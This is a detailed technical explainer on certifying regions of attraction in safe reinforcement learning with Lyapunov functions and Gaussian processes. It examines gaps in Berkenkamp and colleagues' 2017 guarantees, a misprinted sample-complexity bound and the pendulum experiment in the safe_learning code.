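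The repair is to keep the intervals as they are and treat S₀ as a region of attraction in its own right. Bobiti and Lazar prove the theorem needed for this, using a set L that the system never leaves and in which it converges to the target. If v falls by at least a fixed proportion at every state of the level set V(c) outside L, then V(c) is a region of attraction. The system cannot leave V(c), because from outside L it moves to a smaller v and from inside L it stays in L. It also cannot stay outside L forever, because v would then tend to zero, and v is bounded away from zero outside L. So it enters L and converges to the target. The Lyapunov function that proves convergence in L need not be v.

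This theorem concerns a single closed-loop system, and S₀ is known to be safe only under π₀. Once the learner changes its policy, there is no proof for the new policy near the target. In the idealised 2017 algorithm, the new policy may have to match π₀ at the grid points close to the target, because no other actions pass the check there, but it could still differ from π₀ between those points. A simple solution is to switch to π₀ when the system enters S₀ and use the learned policy only outside it.

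### A local proof instead of an assumption

If the dynamics near the target are known well enough, one can prove stability there instead of assuming it. The grid check fails near the target because both sides of the decrease condition shrink to zero while the margin doesn't. Dividing the condition by the distance from the target fixes this. In the example, the ratio of the next state to the present one is 0.5 + 0.5x², and the system approaches zero wherever this ratio is below 1. The ratio is 0.5 at the target and at most 0.52 for |x| up to 0.2, which leaves plenty of room for a margin. The local proof therefore covers more than the hole of radius 0.09, and together with the ring it certifies |x| up to 0.997.

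For systems with several components, the standard tool is linearisation. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) works it out in continuous time. Split the closed-loop dynamics into a linear part and a remainder, x′ = Ax + r(x), where both r and its derivative Dr are zero at the target. If the linear part is stable, there is for any positive definite matrix Q a positive definite matrix P with PA + AᵀP = −Q. For v(x) = xᵀPx this gives

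v′(x) = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP r(x)

Suppose that 2‖P Dr(x)‖ ≤ ρ throughout a level set of v. By the mean value theorem, the last term is then at most ρ|x|². The term before it is at most −λ|x|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. So if ρ < λ, v′ is negative everywhere in the level set except at the target. The factor |x|² cancels, so the program only has to check that 2‖P Dr(x)‖ ≤ ρ. The left-hand side is zero at the target and ρ is positive, so a sufficiently small level set always passes. A textbook theorem guarantees that such a neighbourhood exists, but this computation also gives its size, which we need to check that it covers the hole.

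Methods that use no grid have the same difficulty near the target. A verifier is a program that either proves a condition for every state in a set or returns a state that may violate it. According to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), verifiers may report states arbitrarily close to the target as possible counterexamples, because both sides of the inequality go to zero there. The solver dReal, for instance, decides inequalities only up to a small tolerance, and according to *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023), the target always counts as a violation within that tolerance. Many researchers therefore exclude a ball around the target. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still does so, because numbers near the target become too small for the computer to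 represent.

Other papers add the local proof. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), the excluded ball is so small that the system is exactly linear inside it, and stability there follows if all eigenvalues of the linear map have magnitude below 1. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the remainder near the target and uses a solver for the rest of the level set. For systems that move in steps, *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a certified ellipsoid around the target and backward reachability, which adds the states from which the system enters an already certified set.

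All of these methods assume that the dynamics are known. If a Gaussian process has to supply them, its uncertainty also contributes to the hole, and no grid or Lyapunov function can remove that part. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (2023) explains that, in continuous time, no function can be proved to decrease at a state where the data don't rule out that the system stands still. In the example with β_n σ_n = 0.01, the next state lies within 0.01 of the predicted one, and for |x| up to 0.02 this interval includes the current state. The model's uncertainty alone therefore causes a hole of radius 0.02, and the rest of the 0.188 in the table comes from the grid and the way the test uses v.

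A suitable kernel removes this second cause. If the engineer knows that the target is a true equilibrium, the model error is zero there, and the engineer can use a kernel with a linear factor, like the one in the 2016 pendulum experiment. The standard deviation is then at most proportional to |x|. Suppose that β_n σ_n(x) is at most 0.1|x| near the target. For |x| up to 0.2, the next state is then at most 0.62|x| from zero, so the local proof still works despite the uncertainty.

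### The edge of the level set

The 2017 theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues requires the test only at grid points inside V(c). The grid point nearest to a state just inside the boundary may lie outside V(c), and the proof does not address this case.

Suppose a system has two state components, v(x) = x₁² + x₂², and the grid consists of all points with whole-number coordinates, so that τ = 1. Suppose also that every grid point with v ≤ 8 passes and that (3, 0), where v = 9, fails. The program then accepts c = 8. The state (2.75, 0.4) is in the level set because v = 7.7 there, but the only grid points within distance 1 of it are (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are both outside the set. The check failed at (3, 0), and the theorem does not require a check at (3, 1), so the decrease at this state is unproved.

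The printed condition can certify something false, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 2x(t), which is unstable, with v(x) = x², grid points at the multiples of 0.002, and c so small that V(c) covers only |x| ≤ 0.001. The only grid point in V(c) is the target, x = 0, which the theorem exempts. The condition therefore holds with no points to test, although every other state moves away from the target.

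There are two equivalent repairs, and both need little extra computation. One is to test the grid points of V(c) but certify only the smaller set V(c − L_v τ). If a state x lies in the smaller set, then v is at most v(x) + L_v τ ≤ c at any grid point within distance τ of x, so the program has tested that point. The other is to certify V(c) but also test the grid points just outside it, up to v = c + L_v τ. In the one-component example with τ = 0.001, a perfect model and grid points at the multiples of 0.002, the last point that passes is 0.996 and the first that fails is 0.998. The printed rule allows any c below 0.998², so the certified region could reach almost to 0.998. Subtracting L_v τ = 0.002 from c moves the boundary back to about 0.997, where the cell of the last passing point ends.

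Other papers include the missing condition. Bobiti and Lazar already required in 2016 that the cells around their sample points cover the whole set they want to certify. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, also require a finite set of points that covers the region in which v falls. Their program goes through a grid of the entire state space in increasing order of v, so the additional test takes almost no extra computation. The program only has to continue until v is L_v τ above the level being certified.

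A level set can also extend beyond the box that the grid covers, which leaves part of it unchecked. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* handles this by verifying that the Lyapunov function exceeds c on the whole boundary of the box. This is enough in continuous time, because a trajectory cannot leave the box without crossing its boundary. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary, so one must also check that the next state stays in the box. The 2017 paper avoids this check by assuming that the dynamics map the state space into itself.

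### How many grid points this takes

Let the state have d components, each between −1 and 1, and divide the box into equal cubes with a grid point at the centre of each. If a cube has half-width a, its corners are at distance d·a from the centre in the 1-norm, so a must be τ/d. Each axis then needs d/τ points, and the whole grid has

(d/τ)^d

points. For τ = 0.01 this gives 100 points for one component, 40,000 for two and 25.6 billion for four. The pendulum has two components, and a pendulum on a moving cart has four. A computer that tests a million states per second finishes the pendulum in a twenty-fifth of a second and needs seven hours for the cart. Each test also includes a Gaussian-process prediction, which becomes more expensive with every measurement.

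In the one-component example, τ = 0.01 left a hole of radius 0.29 even with a perfect model. If the radius also shrinks with the square root of τ in four dimensions, halving it takes 256 times as many grid points. In high dimensions, closing the hole with a local proof therefore takes far less computation than using a finer grid.

Bobiti and Lazar also find that the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. They split only the cells that fail, and because the tests are independent, they can run in parallel. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend such an adaptive grid for larger systems. They add that the check need not run in real time, because a policy with a certified region can stay in use for as long as necessary while the program works on the next one.

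## How does the certified region grow as the policy improves, and how far?

With a fixed policy, measurements can only reveal more of the existing region of attraction, whereas a better policy enlarges the region itself. In their 2017 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues do both. After every measurement, the program searches for the policy with the largest certified region, and the learner takes its next measurement inside that region. They analyse an idealised version of this loop, in which the program solves every search problem exactly, and prove that the certified region keeps growing until it reaches a limit that depends on choices the engineer makes before learning starts.

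### Which actions lower v, and which policy can use them

The grid test of the previous section took the action from the policy. It works just as well for any pair of a state x and an action u, because the Gaussian process predicts the next state for untried actions too. Let u_n(x, u) be the upper end of the interval for v at the next state. The decrease set D_n contains all pairs, with x on the grid, for which

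u_n(x, u) < v(x) − Kτ

No policy appears on either side, although the constant K assumes a limit L_π on how fast the policy may vary.

The certified region V(c_n) does need a policy. The program searches all admissible policies, meaning those with Lipschitz constant L_π, and all levels c. It looks for the largest c such that some admissible policy π satisfies

(x, π(x)) ∈ D_n for every grid state x in V(c)

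The winning policy is π_n and the winning level is c_n. By the grid argument, V(c_n) is a region of attraction under π_n with probability at least 1 − δ.

There is also a trial set S_n, which contains the pairs that the learner may try. A pair belongs to it if x lies in V(c_n) and

u_n(x, u) ≤ c_n

This means that the next state is certain, up to the same probability, to lie in V(c_n) again.

Adding an action to the earlier example shows how these sets differ. The system becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + u, with u between −0.3 and 0.3, and v(x) is still x². Admissible policies may change the action by at most 0.1 per unit of distance and must take the action 0 at the target, since otherwise the system could not rest there. The current level c_n is 0.81, so the certified region is |x| ≤ 0.9. The margin Kτ is 0.01, and L_v β_n σ_n, the half-width of the interval for v, is 0.125 everywhere in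 the table.

| state x | action u | v(x) | upper bound on v at the next state | in the decrease set D_n | in the trial set S_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.19 | no | no |
| 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.21 | 0.96 | yes | no |

At x = 0.5, the action 0.3 pushes the state outward and increases v. A policy cannot take this action there and still have a certified region, but the learner can try it once because v at the next state is at most 0.50, and the region includes all states with v up to 0.81. At x = 0.85, the same action could push the state out of the region.

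A certified decrease at one state-action pair, such as (1.1, −0.3), is not enough to put that state in a region of attraction. An admissible policy is zero at the target and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of x, so its strongest possible action towards the target at x = 1.1 is −0.11. That action moves the state further out, to 1.106, so no admissible policy has a region of attraction that includes 1.1, however much the learner finds out about the system.

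Raising L_π to 0.25 would solve this problem, but it would also raise K, and the larger margin would leave fewer pairs in D_n. The engineer has to fix L_π in advance, and a low value excludes useful policies while a high value requires a finer grid.

### Trying an action and recovering from it

Every pair in D_n whose state x lies in V(c_n) is also safe to try, since v at the next state is below v(x), which is at most c_n. The trial set adds the pairs that raise v without leaving the region. The learner needs these pairs because it would learn little about the actions of a better policy if it took only the actions of π_n, which give information about the closed-loop system under π_n.

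An action that raises v is acceptable because the learner can fall back on π_n. Suppose the learner takes the action 0.3 at x = 0.5 and the system moves to 0.61. If the learner then follows π_n, which takes the action −0.1x, the system moves back toward the target through 0.36 and 0.17. The learner can also try another unusual action at 0.61 if the new state-action pair is in the trial set too. The system stays inside V(c_n) through any number of such steps, and the learner can return to π_n after any of them.

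Almost any exploration method will work, as with the 2016 algorithm. The learner takes the method's proposed action if u_n(x, u) is at most c_n, and otherwise follows π_n.

The test is stricter than safety requires, because it forbids actions that would take the system out of V(c_n) even when it could return within a few steps. In his dissertation, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berkenkamp describes the scheme as idealised for this reason and gives a version that plans several steps ahead. This version encloses all possible states after each step in an ellipsoid and accepts a plan only if the last ellipsoid lies inside a known safe set. If it finds no such plan at some step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup policy.

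The dissertation also excludes forbidden states, such as those occupied by an obstacle, from the certified region. It does this from the start by capping c at the largest level whose set contains none of them.

### Measuring where the interval is widest

Among the grid pairs in S_n, the learner measures the one with the widest interval for v at the next state:

(x_n, u_n) = the pair in S_n with the largest u_n(x, u) − l_n(x, u)

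where l_n is the lower end of the interval. (On the left, u_n is the chosen action, and on the right it is the upper bound. The 2017 paper uses the letter for both.) A fresh interval has width 2 L_v β_n σ_n, so this resembles the 2016 rule of measuring where the standard deviation is largest, except that the learner now chooses the action as well as the state.

However, new data can widen an interval. The multiplier β_n rises slowly with the number of measurements, so the interval widens at a pair far from all data, where σ_n hardly changes. With L_v = 2.5 and σ_n = 0.2, a rise of β_n from 2.5 to 2.6 increases the half-width from 1.25 to 1.30. The mean also moves with every measurement. A pair could therefore pass the decrease test and then fail it after more measurements, although the system has not changed.

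To prevent this, Berkenkamp and colleagues again intersect each new interval with all the earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value at once, so their intersection does too. The starting interval in S₀ is an exception near the target, as explained in the previous section. Because of the intersection, the interval can only shrink or stay the same. If the intersection is ever empty, at least one interval was wrong, so either the intervals failed by chance, which has probability at most δ, or an assumption such as the norm bound B_g is false.

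The sets also never shrink. Suppose the trial set has not shrunk so far. The upper bounds have not risen, so every pair that was in the decrease set is still there. The old policy is then still a candidate with its old level, so the new c_n is at least as large as the old one. Because the region is no smaller and the upper bounds are no higher, every pair the learner was allowed to try remains allowed. The learner can therefore change its policy at any moment, because the current state lies in the old region and so also in the new one.

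### The cautious version used in the proof

For the analysis, Berkenkamp and colleagues replace both tests by stricter ones, which extend the neighbour rule of their 2016 proof from states to pairs. A new pair z′ enters the decrease set only if some pair z = (x, u) in the previous trial set S_{n−1} satisfies

u_n(z) − v(x) + K |z − z′| < −Kτ

A new pair z′ whose state lies in V(c_n) enters the trial set only if some z in S_{n−1} satisfies

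u_n(z) + L_v L_f |z − z′| ≤ c_n

The program now evaluates the Gaussian process only at state-action pairs the learner is already allowed to try, so the set grows outward from its edge. The set starts from S₀, here the pairs (x, π₀(x)) for states x in the initial safe set.

The region grows more slowly this way than when using the model's predictions at every state. In the version of the example without an action, with τ = 0.001 and K = 6, neighbouring grid states are 0.002 apart. For the region to advance by one grid state, v must fall by more than 6 × (0.001 + 0.002) = 0.018 at the present edge, compared with 0.006 in the ordinary test. Even with a perfect model, the region then ends at 0.992 instead of 0.996. Near the target, v can fall only slightly, so growth cannot start unless S₀ extends to about |x| = 0.16.

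Part of this caution is unnecessary. K contains the factor L_π + 1 because the policy's action can change between two states in the ordinary test. Here the new action is part of z′, so the distance |z − z′| already includes that change, and L_v L_f + L_v can replace K as the distance's multiplier. With L_v = L_f = 2 and L_π = 5, this reduces the multiplier from 26 to 6.

The definition is also too restrictive as written. Berkenkamp and colleagues put the actions on a grid to have finitely many pairs to count, although the policy may take any value. The cautious decrease set therefore contains only grid actions, and the policy has to choose one of them at every grid state. Suppose the policy may change by 0.1 per unit, neighbouring states are 0.002 apart and grid actions are 0.01 apart. The policy's action can then change by at most 0.0002 from one state to the next, which is too little to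 move from one grid action to another. Outside S₀, it has to take the same action at all grid states on one side of the target, so it cannot push harder further out. The fix is to let the decrease set include actions off the grid, since the Lipschitz argument covers them too, and to keep the action grid only for the trial set.

### What the theorem guarantees

As in their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues compare the result with a hypothetical learner that starts from the same S₀. This learner knows v at the next state up to an error ε, but only at state-action pairs it may try under the same safety rule. It also knows the Lipschitz constants and always finds the best admissible policy.

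The comparison learner repeats three operations, starting with S = S₀.

1. It collects the pairs that must lower v. These are the pairs z′ for which some z = (x, u) in S satisfies v(f(z)) − v(x) + ε + K |z − z′| < −Kτ, together with the pairs in S₀.
2. It finds the largest level set that an admissible policy can fill with such pairs. Let c be its level.
3. It adds to S every pair z′ in this level set for which some z in S satisfies v(f(z)) + ε + L_v L_f |z − z′| ≤ c.

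The learner stops when a pass adds nothing more, and we write its final set as R̄_ε(S₀). If ε = 0, the learner has the exact values, and R̄₀(S₀) is at least as large as R̄_ε(S₀).

Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper assumes the norm bound B_g, sub-Gaussian noise, the multiplier β_n from the first section and the sampling rule above. Write A(π) for the true region of attraction under a policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following statements hold together:

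- V(c_n) ⊆ A(π_n). The certified region is a true region of attraction for the current policy.
- f(x, u) ∈ A(π_n) for every pair (x, u) in S_n. No permitted trial takes the system to a state from which π_n cannot recover it.
- R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ S_n ⊆ R̄₀(S₀). The learner may try everything that the comparison learner with error ε may try, and nothing that the exact one may not.

The two safety statements and the upper limit R̄₀(S₀) hold from the start, but the lower limit R̄_ε(S₀) cannot, because the learner begins with only S₀. The proof shows that the lower limit holds after at most n\* measurements, although the paper states all of these results for every n > 0.

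### Why the growth cannot stall

The proof follows a pattern used in the safe tuning of controller parameters, as in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). There, a program repeatedly tests the parameter setting it is most uncertain about. The tests can yield only a limited amount of information, so after a bounded number of them the safe set must grow if it can. The control problem is harder because the safety of a state-action pair depends on the whole policy.

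Start with the limit on information, for a state with one component. Let s_i be the model's standard deviation at the pair of the i-th measurement, just before that measurement. The measurement then yields the information ½ ln(1 + s_i²/σ²), and the sum over n measurements is at most γ_n. With k(z, z) = 1, the standard deviation is at most 1, and then

s_i² ≤ ln(1 + s_i²/σ²) / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

The width of the interval for v at that pair, w_i, is at most 2 L_v β_n s_i. Squaring and adding up gives

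w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n² ≤ C L_v² β_n² γ_n, where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

With q state components, the right-hand side gets an additional factor q.

Suppose the trial set stays the same during r measurements. The learner picks the widest interval each time, and intervals never widen, so the widths w_i cannot increase. The last squared width is therefore at most the average squared width, which is at most C q L_v² β_n² γ_n / r. When r is large enough, no interval in the trial set is wider than ε.

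Each upper bound u_n is now at most ε above the true value, so the learner has all the information that the comparison learner would have about the same set. Every pair that the comparison learner would add therefore passes the learner's own tests. If the comparison learner could add a new pair to the trial set, the trial set would grow, which contradicts the assumption. So the trial set already contains R̄_ε(S₀), since it includes the comparison learner's starting set S₀ and a larger starting set never leads to a smaller result.

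It remains to count how often the set can grow. Each time, it gains at least one pair. It never goes beyond R̄₀(S₀), because the upper bounds are not below the true values, so a learner with exact knowledge would accept every pair that passes. If R̄₀(S₀) has N pairs, there are at most N rounds of growth. The total number of measurements n\* is then the smallest n with

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≥ C q L_v² N / ε²

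### The misprint and an example

The theorem as printed in 2017 has L_v² in the denominator on the right-hand side, and N + 1 in place of N. The appendix derives the bound with L_v² in the numerator, as above, but its final formula omits the square on β_n. Berkenkamp's dissertation again misplaces L_v² in the theorem but has it in the numerator in the derivation.

Rescaling v shows that the correct factor is L_v²/ε², not the printed 1/(L_v² ε²). Replacing v by 10v leaves the level sets unchanged, and an error of 10ε in the new function corresponds to an error of ε in the old one, so the number of measurements should stay the same. Both L_v and ε become ten times as large, which leaves L_v²/ε² unchanged but makes 1/(L_v² ε²) 10,000 times smaller. With the printed factor, the theorem would therefore guarantee the same result from far fewer measurements just because v was expressed in different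 units.

For a concrete number, take L_v = 2, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and one state component. Let N be 1,000, which is about the number of grid states between −1 and 1 in the example when the only action is 0. As in the first section, let γ_n be 10, so that β_n is about 2.5. Then C = 8 / ln 101 = 1.73, and

n\* ≈ 1.73 × 4 × 1,000 / 0.01 × (2.5² × 10) ≈ 43 million

The printed formula would give 2.7 million. Collecting 43 million measurements at a hundred per second takes five days, and the matrix K_n in the Gaussian process would be 43 million by 43 million.

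The bound gives an even larger n\*, because γ_n cannot stay at 10 while n rises into the millions. γ_n enters the bound both directly and through β_n. If γ_n were 100, the multiplier would be 5.1 and n\* would be about 1.8 billion.

With ε = 0.1, the region grows only if v falls by more than 0.118 at its edge. In the example without an action, growth starts only if S₀ reaches about |x| = 0.43. The guaranteed region then extends to about 0.93, while the true region extends to 1. Setting ε to 0.01 would move the guaranteed edge to about 0.992 but require at least a hundred times as many measurements.

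### A bound without the factor for the grid

The 43 million is large mostly because the proof assumes that each round of growth adds a single pair and needs another 43,000 measurements, as if no data carried over from the round before.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) avoids this for a related problem, in which the dynamics are known but a safety constraint, such as the position of obstacles, is not. The learner may measure at any safe state where the interval is at least ε wide. After n such measurements, the sum of the squared widths is at least nε². This sum has an upper limit that holds for the whole run, however often the safe set grows. The number of measurements is therefore at most this limit divided by ε², a bound that does not include the size of the grid.

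The same step works for the 2017 algorithm with a small change. Before each measurement, the program would recompute its three sets until they stop growing. The learner would then measure only pairs whose interval is at least ε wide, and stop when none remain. By the argument above, the trial set then contains R̄_ε(S₀). In the example this takes at most about 43,000 measurements instead of 43 million, or 1.8 million if γ_n is 100. The change also gives the learner a stopping test it can compute, whereas it could not compute n\* beforehand because N depends on the unknown dynamics.

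The weaker sampling rule also suits a physical machine. Prajapat and colleagues point out that earlier work requires measuring at the most uncertain state, which is needlessly restrictive for a system that has to travel there. Their time bound includes the travel time. If a trip to the chosen state and back takes ten seconds, 43,000 measurements take about five days.

Neither figure is a forecast. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' example with a one-dimensional state, the learner measures where the interval is widest, and the region reaches its final size after 30 measurements. Such a run can be short because nearby states are strongly correlated under the Gaussian process, so one measurement narrows the intervals at many pairs, whereas the proof relies on only one new pair per round.

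### What "full exploration" means

Berkenkamp and colleagues call R̄_ε(S₀) a natural notion of full exploration and the most that any safe algorithm with the same knowledge and policy class could reach. The example shows that these conditions exclude a good deal.

The Lyapunov function is fixed, so the certified region can only be one of its level sets, however much data is collected. If a system returns to the target from every state between −2 and 0.5, the function v(x) = x² can certify at most the states between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 40 percent of the full interval.

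The class of policies also limits the region. With actions up to 0.3, the best possible policy brings the example system back from any |x| below 1.22. If the policy can change by at most 0.1 per unit of x (L_π = 0.1), that limit drops to 1.095, and under the theorem a learner that approaches 1.095 counts as having explored everything.

"The same knowledge" refers to Lipschitz constants and values inside the current set, but the Gaussian process usually contains more. For example, an engineer who knows that the model error is proportional to x can choose a linear kernel. If the data then determine the error at x = 0.1 to within 0.01, they also determine it at x = 1 to within 0.1. The program can certify distant states directly, whereas the comparison learner has to advance one grid state at a time. An algorithm that uses the model's predictions everywhere may therefore certify pairs outside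 R̄₀(S₀). *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) instead defines its limit through the Gaussian process. A set is reachable if the model would eventually classify it as safe as measurements inside the current safe set become ever more precise.

Like the 2016 algorithm, the theorem assumes that the learner can drive the system to any state in the certified region, and this assumption can fail badly. If the largest action in the example is reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, some policy brings the system back from every |x| below 1.09. But if the learner starts near the target and pushes outward with full force at every step, the state climbs only to 0.21, where the system pulls inward as strongly as the learner can push. Unless someone places the system further out by hand, the learner never gets a measurement beyond 0.21. Its trial set may well include pairs at 0.5, and the sampling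 rule will keep selecting them, but the intervals there narrow only as far as the data from states closer to the target allow.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) covers systems with finitely many states, and its goal includes a state only if the system can reach it safely and also return from it. In the 2017 paper, the Lyapunov function ensures only that the system can return.

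Even a goal that includes both conditions may be out of reach for some systems. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can only turn counter-clockwise and has an obstacle at an unknown point on its circle. Locating the obstacle requires approaching it, and by then the pendulum cannot turn back. Their guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems by assumption. They show that the assumption holds for locally controllable systems, which include cars, wheeled robots and drones.

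The proof that the region keeps growing also requires the program to find the best policy exactly after every measurement. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that this search is intractable in general. The action chosen at one grid state restricts the choice at its neighbours, so the program cannot settle the states one by one, and the permitted actions at a state need not form a single range. An approximate search does not endanger safety, because the program certifies the policy it returns before the learner uses it. But if the search misses the policy that would have enlarged the region, the learner can stop short of R̄_ε(S₀) even though its data would have allowed it to go on. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore implemented an algorithm that keeps the safety guarantee but not the growth guarantee.

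## What does the practical algorithm do, and what did its experiment show?

The idealised search is intractable, and it scores policies only by the size of their certified region, not by how well they control the system. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore used a simpler loop in their 2017 experiment.

1. The program improves the policy by gradient descent, which lowers the expected cost plus a penalty for violating the decrease condition.
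2. It keeps this policy fixed and finds the largest c for which every grid state x in V(c) passes the test u_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Kτ.
3. The learner picks a state-action pair from which the next state is certain to lie in V(c), measures there and adds the result to the Gaussian process.

If a bad update shrinks the region, the learner goes back to the previous policy, which is still safe in its own region. The earlier certificate is about the machine, which has not changed, so it still holds with the same probability, even if the newest model would no longer certify the old policy.

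### What gradient descent minimises

The cost r(x, u) of a single step grows with the distance from the target and with the torque. The cost-to-go J(x) is the sum of these costs along the trajectory that starts at x, with each step counting 0.98 times as much as the one before. The program computes J from the model's predicted next state m(x, u) and ignores the uncertainty. For each sampled state x, it then minimises

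r(x, π(x)) + 0.98 J(m(x, π(x))) + λ [u_n(x, π(x)) − v(x) + Kτ]

The bracket is the amount by which x misses the test of step 2, and the weight λ is 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues also use J as the Lyapunov candidate, so v = J. The upper bound u_n is then J(m) + L_v β_n σ_n, and the expression becomes

r + 1.98 J(m) + L_v β_n σ_n + Kτ − J(x)

The last term does not depend on the new policy. The σ_n term penalizes actions whose effects are uncertain, and Kτ penalizes policies that change sharply from one state to the next, because K contains L_π.

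The bracket can also be negative and is not clipped at zero, so a state that satisfies the decrease condition by a wide margin lowers the total and can outweigh a state that violates it. Gradient descent therefore only makes the condition more likely to hold, and the check in step 2 is needed to determine where it does.

### The simulated pendulum of 2017

The code is public as *safe_learning* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017), and one of its notebooks runs the pendulum experiment. The notebook gives many details that the paper leaves out, though it may have changed since the paper appeared.

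The true pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a friction coefficient of 0.1 N·m·s/rad. The motor's maximum torque of 0.37 N·m balances gravity at 30 degrees. The prior model is a linear approximation with a mass of 0.1 kg and no friction.

The wrong mass makes the model overstate only the effect of the motor, by half, because the acceleration from a torque u is u/(ml²) while the acceleration from gravity doesn't depend on mass. A policy that is optimal for the model therefore pushes too weakly. The model also predicts that the motor can save a pendulum at rest from as far as 43 degrees.

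Each of the two state components has its own Gaussian process, whose kernel is the sum of two parts. A linear kernel in angle, velocity and torque models errors in the model's coefficients, such as those caused by using the wrong mass. The product of a Matérn and a linear kernel in the angle models the error from replacing sin ψ with a straight line. Both parts are zero at the target, so the uncertainty there is also zero.

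The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, whose output stage keeps the torque within the motor's limit. The program stores J at 55 × 55 points and interpolates linearly between them. The certification grid is much finer, with 2,001 × 1,501 points (about three million states), and covers angles up to 60 degrees and velocities up to 6.6 radians per second.

Training starts with 3,000 gradient steps on the prior model, without the penalty. The notebook then defines the initial safe set as a small ellipse from the linear quadratic regulator for the prior model. For a pendulum at rest, the edge of this ellipse is at about 9 degrees, if we use the notebook's cost weights and treat time as continuous. After 400 more gradient steps, with the penalty, the program runs five rounds. In each round it takes ten measurements, recomputes J, makes 200 gradient steps and certifies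 a new region.

The program samples training states from the whole grid area, so half of them lie beyond 30 degrees. No policy can recover a pendulum from such an angle unless it is already swinging back fast enough. Many of the penalty terms therefore come from unrecoverable states, and these terms affect the same network weights as the terms from states at the edge of the certified region.

### The regions, the cost and the missing falls

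After 50 measurements, the certified region was clearly larger than the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction of the learned policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot these regions but do not report their areas.

They also report that control performance improved drastically, showing this with a plot of trajectories but giving no number for the cost. In the notebook, the comparison starts from a single state, 30 degrees from upright and swinging back at 2.2 radians per second, and runs for 100 steps. The baseline is the regulator designed for the wrong model. The notebook adds up the cost of both runs, but the public copy contains no output, so it doesn't show the size of the improvement. A comparison from one starting state is also weak evidence about performance in the rest of the region.

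The pendulum never fell during learning, but in *safe_learning* it also never had to swing from one measurement to the next. The program picks a state and an action, evaluates the true equations there and passes the next state to the model without adding noise. A conference reviewer of the paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues objected to this idea in general, because a learner can't sample any state-action pair it likes and may have to plan several steps ahead to reach one. If the certified regions were right, the experiment shows that the pendulum could have recovered from every measurement the learner requested. It doesn't show whether a learner could have reached the 50 sampled states, or how many extra steps that would have taken.

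### Departures that only slow the growth

Several simplifications cost the guarantee on growth but leave safety alone, because the program still certifies every policy before the learner relies on it.

| In the theory | In the implementation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| exact search for the policy with the largest region | gradient descent on one neural network | the program can miss a better policy |
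| any action in the trial set | actions within 2 percent of the largest torque from the policy's own action | the learner finds out little about very different policies |
| the widest interval among all pairs in the trial set | the widest interval among 1,000 sampled states | some measurements are less informative than they could be |
| intersection of each interval with all earlier ones | current intervals only | a state that has passed can fail later |
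| a new policy after every measurement | a new policy after every ten | improvements come later |

The limit on actions makes sense because gradient descent changes the policy only a little in each round, so data about distant actions would rarely help to certify the next policy. But the limit may prevent the learner from ever finding a quite different and better way to control the system.

### A multiplier of 2

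Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the confidence multiplier at 2 because the theoretical value is conservative. They acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states together. If the model error behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process, each confidence interval has about a 95 percent chance of being right, so an average of about 150,000 intervals would be wrong over the three million grid states. In practice, the errors at different states depend on the same few coefficients, so either nearly all the intervals are right or the intervals across a whole area are wrong.

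The intervals in this experiment were probably valid at all states anyway, for a reason that would not apply to a real machine. *safe_learning* sets the variances of the linear kernel from the true dynamics. Each variance is the squared difference between the true coefficient and the one in the prior model, with a small lower limit. For a linear error with coefficients w₁, w₂ and w₃ and kernel variances s₁², s₂² and s₃², the squared RKHS norm is at most

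w₁²/s₁² + w₂²/s₂² + w₃²/s₃²

Every term is at most 1 because of how the program chooses the variances, so the norm is at most √3, or about 1.73. Because the measurements contain no noise, the multiplier only has to be as large as the norm bound B_g. A multiplier of 2 is enough for the linear part of the error and leaves some room for the rest.

An engineer with a real pendulum does not know the true coefficients. If one coefficient were off by three times the assumed amount, the norm could reach √(9 + 1 + 1) ≈ 3.3, and a multiplier of 2 would no longer be safe. The notebook also computes the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from the true system, whereas an engineer would need an upper bound that holds for every plausible mass and friction. The experiment therefore tests the method with a well-calibrated model but does not show how to calibrate one.

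### Local slopes

The implementation replaces L_v, the steepest slope of v anywhere, with a local slope. Berkenkamp and colleagues say this greatly speeds up exploration without affecting the guarantees. The guarantees are unaffected if the local slope is valid everywhere the next state may lie. The documentation page for safe_learning's *Lyapunov* requires only that it be valid within one grid constant of each state. Here the grid constant is 0.002 in rescaled units, and the uncertainty about the next state can be larger than that.

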